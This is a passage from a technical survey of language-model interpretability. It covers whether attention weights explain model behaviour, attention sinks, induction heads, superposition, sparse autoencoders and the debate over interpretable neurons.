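In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5 per cent of the variation in these contributions. Leaving out the first token of each text raised the figure to 44.9 per cent, and also multiplying each weight by the cosine raised it to 83.4 per cent. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also checked whether contributions predict anything about the model's behaviour. They ranked tokens by four different measures, set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model then predicted the text.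 On all four models they tried, raw attention weights gave the worst ranking and contributions the best. However, a contribution describes the output of one layer, and later layers may not use what that layer adds, or may cancel it.

### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. When no earlier word is useful, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama this token marks the start of the text and is identical in every prompt. StreamingLLM, a method for processing very long texts, relies on this effect. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), a paper on robot control, recounts that StreamingLLM's developers found a model can continue processing text without further training if the software keeps the keys and values of the first few tokens.

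Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that an attention sink does more than switch a head off. The usual account is that a sink has a very short value vector, so a head that attends to it outputs almost nothing. They found that in Llama the sink's value vector also points slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, whereas the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. When they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions got steadily worse, which should hardly happen if the sink only absorbed spare attention. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that add up from many weakly attended tokens.

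More weight on the sink therefore doesn't always mean a smaller output from the head. Suppose the sink value has length 0.5, the mix of other values has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.2. If all the weight is on the sink, the head's output has length 0.5. If 76 per cent is on the sink, the two vectors partly cancel and the output has length of about 0.41. So a heatmap in which the first token dominates is only weak evidence that the model is using that token's meaning, or that the head is idle.

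### Positions that hold more than their own word

A heatmap labels every position with the token that appears there in the text. This label accurately describes the model's vector at that position only before the first layer. After that, the vector can contain information from any earlier token.

Suppose that a head in layer 1 copies information from position A to position C, and a head at the final position in layer 2 puts nearly all its weight on C. The layer 2 heatmap shows almost no attention to A, although A may have determined the answer. So low attention to a word in one layer does not show that the word had no influence. To rule out influence using the weights alone, one would have to find a zero weight on every route from the word to the output, through every layer. This almost never happens in practice, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position that a head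 is allowed to see.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLMs Explain't* when they tried to use attention to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They traced each position's vector through the layers and found that by the middle of the network it was much less similar to its own token's embedding. They also found that the heatmaps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the match scores.

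The result with the disrupted heatmaps is a warning that a sensible-looking pattern can appear even when the relation it seems to depict is gone. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for it, so it is hard to judge how much structure remained. Their finding on similarity is weaker evidence than they claim. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the vector at a position can become less similar to its original embedding while still containing it. If the embedding has length 1 and the layers add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the similarity falls from 1 to about 0.1, but the sum still includes the whole embedding. They can fairly conclude only that nobody should assume a position in a deep layer represents its word alone.

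### Heatmaps on trial in 2019

The dispute over attention as explanation began before most researchers had moved to transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions while keeping a running summary. A single attention layer then averages the vectors from all the words, and the model computes its output from that average. They trained these models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

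If attention shows which words matter, it should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly, and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, on posts about baseball, to 0.47, on hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer.

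They then tested whether different attention weights would have changed the answer. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and the output often barely changed. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. One film review scored 0.01, meaning strongly negative, whether the attention was on "waste" or on "was". Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them revealed the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

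In an independent study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention weights an easier test to pass. They tested only whether the weights identified the vectors that mattered to the attention layer itself, rather than the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. In one design, the last attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. The researchers erased the sentence with the highest weight, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of erasing a random sentence.

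The top sentence mattered more than the random one. On one of the four datasets, 8.7 per cent of decisions changed only when the top sentence was erased, and 1.3 per cent only when the random one was. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. This is partly because of redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough for the decision.

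Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, then repeated the test with items ordered by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed words together, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result with the simple encoder.

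### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention correlated poorly with other measures but objected to the alternative heatmaps. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time, independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend in those ways. Having another possible explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

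"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first replaced the learned attention with equal weights on all words. If a model does just as well this way, shuffling its attention weights can't show anything about attention in models that need it. The second retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the heatmaps vary from that alone. The third gave the learned weights, frozen, to a simpler network that processes each word separately, to check whether the weights pick out useful words. The fourth trained an entire model to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, for two medical tasks and two sets of film reviews (SST contains single sentences and IMDb full reviews).

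| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM, trained to attend differently | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
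| Word-by-word network, weights from the normal BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from a BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Giving every token equal attention weight lowered the BiLSTM's performance very little on SST and even less on two news tasks, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped for that reason. Models retrained from different random starts attended quite differently from one another on records without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's divergent heatmaps are less surprising there. This variation is also a problem for people who use heatmaps, because another random start would have given them a different one.

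The weights from the normal BiLSTM helped the word-by-word network more than the weights it learned for itself on all four tasks, so attention had learned something about which words are useful. The weights from the models trained to attend differently were much less useful on three tasks, but part of the drop may be because these models had diverged further from the original than those in the third row. This test measures whether the weights are useful to a second network, so it does not show that the BiLSTM based its own decisions on the highlighted words.

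The third row supports Jain and Wallace. A single trained model can match the original's accuracy and nearly all its output probabilities while attending in a substantially different way. The differences in attention were smaller, though, than those Jain and Wallace had found by altering the attention for one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

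Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", was too strong, since trained attention is far from arbitrary. But people commonly read the darkest word in an attention heatmap as the one that decided the prediction, and nobody in the dispute showed that this reading is justified. Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments are the most direct evidence against it because they measured changes in the model's decision.

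*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides argued mainly from experiments. Most of those experiments were on recurrent networks with one attention layer. These networks move information between words before attention is applied, which is why equal weights can work so well. A transformer has no other way to move information between positions, so its attention matters more to its performance. But each heatmap also shows a smaller part of the computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and every head after the first layer reads vectors that earlier heads have already mixed.

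### Other ways to score the input

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were defending attention at all. Researchers usually said they wanted to tell a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, which is what saliency methods are designed to do. These methods follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step. They are also easy to implement, since a common software library can compute a gradient in one line of code.

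Saliency methods differ in what they measure. A plain gradient measures the model's sensitivity to a word, and multiplying it by the input estimates how much the word contributed. If a model computes 3*x* + *y* and receives *x* = 0 and *y* = 2, it is more sensitive to *x*, but the whole output comes from *y*. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, which helps when a model's response has levelled off. Occlusion removes a word and records how the output changes.

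Bastings and Filippova's argument is convincing for the purpose they describe, and they acknowledge the weaknesses of the alternatives. A text with a word blanked out may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word is missing. Even an accurate list of scores for the input words doesn't show what the model did with those words.

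Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the literature from this dispute in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022) and found that whether attention explains a model's output depends partly on the task. When a model classifies a single text, its attention may work as little more than a gate, and changing it does limited harm. In translation, or in comparing two sentences, altering the learned weights damages performance much more, and the weights agree better with other measures of importance. The review also covers work in which several explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. This weakens the correlation argument that both sides had accepted in 2019, because attention can hardly be expected to match other methods that do not match each other.

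People often find heatmaps convincing. In one experiment from the review, human judges agreed closely on whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to a prediction. That is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, plausibility cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to how the model works. Researchers can train a model so that its heatmap shows little attention on words the model still relies on.

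Researchers can test whether attention has a causal effect in a transformer by changing one head's weights or output and then running the remaining layers as usual. Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical objection by Christopher Grimsley and others, who argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while holding everything else in the network constant. That requirement is too strict, because researchers testing a cause need to hold constant only what comes before it, and its effects should be free to follow.

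### Induction heads

Research on induction heads shows what attention patterns can contribute when combined with experiments of this kind. When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the word that followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next. On a heatmap this would be a line from "cat" to "sat", which a reader could easily mistake for a grammatical link between a noun and its verb.

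*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses repeated sequences of random tokens, which rules out grammar as an explanation for what a head attends to. On these sequences, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the attended token's logit. Attention weights can establish only where the head attends, not its effect on the logit.

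The mechanism needs heads in two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this record, and the head copies "sat" towards the output. The mechanism depends on the same mixing of positions that makes ordinary heatmaps misleading, so the line from "cat" to "sat" makes sense only if the reader knows what the earlier head wrote at "sat".

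Olsson and colleagues tested whether these heads also account for in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner or later, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

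"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers. For large models, it rates the evidence as medium and correlational, since other mechanisms may have developed at the same time.

Later research has supported the mechanism but complicated the larger claim. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the weight matrices implementing an induction head in a small transformer have a simple structure. The paper proves that, for a simplified version of the architecture and task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In its experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the head's appearance. This explanation is unusually complete because it covers both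 what the head computes and how training produces it.

In larger models, heads other than induction heads may matter more for learning a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The two groups overlap little, and the ablations show that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads. Olsson and colleagues measured how much prediction generally improves over the course of a text rather than success at particular tasks, so both findings can be right. Function-vector heads also score fairly high on tests for induction, so a researcher who looked only for the induction pattern could find it in a head that mainly does something else.

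*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes an ablation that illustrates the limits of heatmaps. It sets the outputs of the most induction-like heads to zero, leaves their queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. A removed head keeps the same heatmap even though it no longer contributes anything.

### Attention in recent large models

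Researchers still use attention weights as evidence, usually by correlating them with something else. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) examines prompts that contain scored worked examples. While writing an answer, the model gave more attention to examples with higher scores. The average rank correlation was 0.31 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 0.43 in the 70-billion version, where it reached 0.71 in layer 68 of 80. These correlations cannot establish whether the extra attention is what makes the high-scoring examples influential. Testing that requires interventions, which the paper also carries out on individual heads.

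*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) links attention to mistakes. Its questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false but the correct answer is still yes. The researchers measured the share of attention from the prompt's last token that went to the claim. In all ten models, this share was higher on questions the model got wrong, and in nine the difference was statistically significant, even after accounting for the claim's length. Greater attention to the claim may cause these mistakes. Or some false claims may be hard for the model to set aside, and this difficulty may both increase attention and cause errors. In that case, reducing the attention would not help.

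An experiment can separate these possibilities by shifting attention and checking whether the answer changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) does this with GPT-2, OPT and two small Llama models. The researchers first verify that their intervention has redistributed 16 to 24 per cent of the attention, then test whether behaviour changes in the direction they predicted. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could just mean that the intervention had failed. The source of the attention also matters, because taking weight from the first token weakens whatever the sink was cancelling, and the model's behaviour might then change for reasons unrelated to the words that gained attention.

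## Superposition and the search for readable units

An explanation of what a model is doing has to name the parts that do it. The account of induction heads works because each part's function can be described in a sentence. The neuron looks like the natural part to name in the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a model's weights.

Researchers who catalogued what activates individual neurons found many that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Saying that the model chose a label because that neuron was active explains little, since the neuron could indicate either a cat or a car. The leading theory is that networks store more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

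### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two neurons and has to keep track of three colours, an example that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also uses. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. The network can instead space three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a colour by adding its vector to the total. It reads a colour back by taking the dot product of the total with that colour's direction, as an attention head does with a query and a key. The cosine of the 120-degree angle between colour directions is −0.5, so each reading also includes minus half of every other colour present.

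| Colours present | Stored vector | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted part of each reading is called interference. When one colour is present, the network can remove all the interference with ReLU, a common nonlinear function that sets negative readings to zero. When two are present, ReLU leaves the right two colours at half their strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this case from having no colours. The scheme therefore suits sparse features, which are each absent most of the time, so few occur together.

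A better reader can recover more from the same two numbers. If at least one colour is always absent, subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives the exact answer for one colour or two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole theory around the fact that how many features a layer can hold depends on how they are read. For a purely linear reader to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a vector need a width that grows little faster than that number.

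Each neuron in the example responds to more than one colour. The first has an activation of 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. The second has an activation of 0 for red and activations of opposite sign for green and blue. A researcher who studied the neurons separately would call both polysemantic, but could name everything the network stores if they knew the directions for the three colours.

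But polysemantic neurons don't prove that features outnumber dimensions. Suppose a network with two neurons stored two features at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons, at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features wouldn't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a reader can recover the features, without referring to neurons.

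### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They gave a small network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

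Interference in the pentagon is moderate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when two neighbouring features are active together, a reading that should be 1 comes out as 1.31, since their directions are 72 degrees apart. Large models have much more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Even if a hundred other features were active at full strength in random directions, their combined interference would be only about 0.16, so a feature of strength 1 would still stand out.

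The superposition hypothesis is that real networks use this room. Elhage and colleagues write that the networks people train may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" that would have a neuron for every feature. The toy models show that superposition can arise, and the geometry shows that large models have space for it, but neither shows how much of it a real language model contains. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise.

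They also distinguished feed-forward blocks from the residual stream. A feed-forward block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on its individual entries. Rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would produce a model with identical outputs, so there is no reason to expect its 4,096 entries to be meaningful individually.

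### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that outnumber the neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes an activation vector *x* from the language model and computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each entry in a large dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

It then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary's directions *d*ᵢ, each of length 1:

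*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Gradient descent adjusts the directions, the matrix *W* and the offsets *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. Some later designs drop the second term and cap the number of active features instead. The objective does not directly reward features that people can understand. Researchers hope that if the model builds its activations from a few sparse features, the reconstruction that minimises the objective will use the same ones.

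In an early study, Bricken and colleagues found that features were much easier to interpret than neurons. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A human rater then gave samples of neurons and features a score out of 14 for how well a clear hypothesis explained them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12. Some features responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

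Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Nobody had specified the feature beforehand, but it had both a recognisable meaning and a causal effect on the model's output.

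### Where the dictionaries fall short

A dictionary that rebuilds activations imperfectly leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations, but variance is a poor measure of how much the missing part affects the model's output. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured that effect in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

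*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) gave an even worse estimate of between a tenth and a hundredth of the original compute for the best autoencoders then available. That is for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a computation through the model requires several. Bushnaq argues that researchers had hidden the problem by reporting the loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes much more training. The compute estimates are extrapolations, and Neel Nanda replied that converting loss to compute is hard to do well, but what the autoencoders miss is still too large to ignore.

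The training objective causes another problem. In the colour example, red and green together give the vector (0.5, 0.87), which also has a length of 1. A dictionary of three colours needs two features at full strength to rebuild it, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an extra entry for yellow, pointing in exactly that direction, needs only one feature, for a penalty of λ. If red and green often occur together, training will favour the yellow entry even though the network has no separate feature for yellow.

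Real dictionaries do something similar, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, while the one with 4,096 features had three, one each for digits, letters and text encoded from ordinary characters. The split may reflect finer distinctions that the model makes, or only the larger number of features available. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So we can't assume that the features in either a larger or a smaller dictionary are the basic units.

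Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over information from a more general one, is harder to notice. In *A Is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues looked for features that track a word's first letter. One feature appeared to activate on words beginning with S, but it did not activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word already carried that information. The researchers checked hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing their size or sparsity would not solve the problem. Someone who relied on the S feature would find it convincing on most words, but would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter when the feature was inactive.

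Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Dictionaries of 131,072 features had only about 30 per cent in common. This could happen even if every feature were real, since each dictionary could contain a different sample of the model's millions of features. In that case, no single dictionary would be a complete list of what the model represents. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

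The most influential failure of sparse autoencoders came in a practical test. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether they help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, was almost perfect when given the model's full activation vector, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. A classifier given only the single best autoencoder feature did much worse. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 classification datasets and similarly finds no consistent advantage.

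These tests favour the probe in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples. Autoencoders might find features that nobody thought to look for, and tests on known categories don't measure that. Still, a dictionary that contained the model's own concept of a harmful request should have done better. The DeepMind team gave autoencoders lower priority, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe a wider move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where they can measure progress.

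### The case for neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an unfair comparison had made neurons look bad. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the output of each feed-forward block, after the block's final matrix had mixed its neurons together.

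Arora and colleagues tested neurons and block outputs on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the highest-ranked units and set all the others to their average activations. Preserving the preference took about a hundred times fewer units with neurons than with block outputs. With a better method of estimating contributions, it took about as few neurons as autoencoder features. About 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely, and setting only those neurons to their averages nearly eliminated it.

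They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions in the set.

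A small set of neurons can control one task even if every neuron in it also does unrelated things elsewhere. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the stronger claim that most neurons have one job. He helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. Neurons in models like Qwen and Llama can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is called a pole. Counting the poles separately makes sense because the model adds a neuron's output vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

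Cammarata retrained Inception v1, the source of the cat-and-car neuron, with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. When there were fewer neurons, they covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of combining unrelated ones. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make the original model's neurons hard to interpret. It also fits an older finding that might seem to count against neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reported that the 560 people in its experiments found dictionary features of image models easier to interpret than neurons, above all in the deepest layers.

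In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) made more systematic measurements of a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feed-forward block into many small blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

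Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could undo. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests are demanding, since a description that merely sounds right should fail at least the token-by-token prediction. They still acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

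*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In it, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

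### Weak activations, and what counts as one job

Goodfire's results depend on how much of a neuron's activity one has to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply on LessWrong, applied the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

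| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent also omits the neurons in one expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left untouched. When inneratom-ai included those neurons, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 per cent were enough. That is still sparse, so the correction weakens Goodfire's result but doesn't overturn it.

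A 2.9 per cent rise in loss isn't negligible by Bushnaq's standard either. In a 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that rule, the rise would be like training the model with a little over half its compute. The conversion is rough, but the result is better than the tenth that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, even though Goodfire removed activations in every layer and the autoencoder replaced them in only one. On this measure, the strongest neurons describe a model better than a dictionary does, but they still leave out something the model uses.

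The figure of 90 per cent depends even more on judgement. Cammarata says that it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to red campaign hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic to other voyages and steam engines. Most people would accept these as related. But another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. The neuron's history explains its behaviour, but it doesn't make "iy" and "do it yourself" one thing, and someone told only that the finished neuron "detects iy" would still predict its behaviour wrongly.

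The rise to 90 per cent from earlier figures also reflects a change in standards, along with real improvement. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That project used an older model and weaker tools, and it measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activations. The inneratom-ai post announces a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure directly. Some researchers have not changed their view. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from "widespread polysemanticity" and design a system of several AI agents to describe each neuron's separate meanings.

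The John neuron looks simple when we count its outputs instead of its inputs, but the label "adds John" describes only what the neuron does to the answer. An observer who sees it fire can't tell from that alone whether the text is about scripture or password cracking. The output may also have more than one effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron also adds one fixed vector at varying strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the experiment shows that later layers can respond to one direction in several ways, but not that they do so for ordinary neurons. It is still a good reason to test a neuron at several strengths before giving it one label.

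### The text, the lens and the company

What a neuron appears to represent also depends on the text used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron could seem to represent one clear concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for testing Goodfire's methods on less ordinary material, such as random gibberish, invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safety training. People want interpretability largely for cases of unexpected behaviour, and good results on familiar text may not carry over to those cases.

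The comparison with random text makes the 95 per cent figure easier to reach too. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, the description "states in the American West" would separate those passages from random ones almost as well as the correct description. Passages about Utah would be a better test. The figure is also less useful when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and its description is right for 95 per cent of the passages where it fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. It could be a fair summary of the neuron and still be nearly useless for predicting when the neuron fires in ordinary text.

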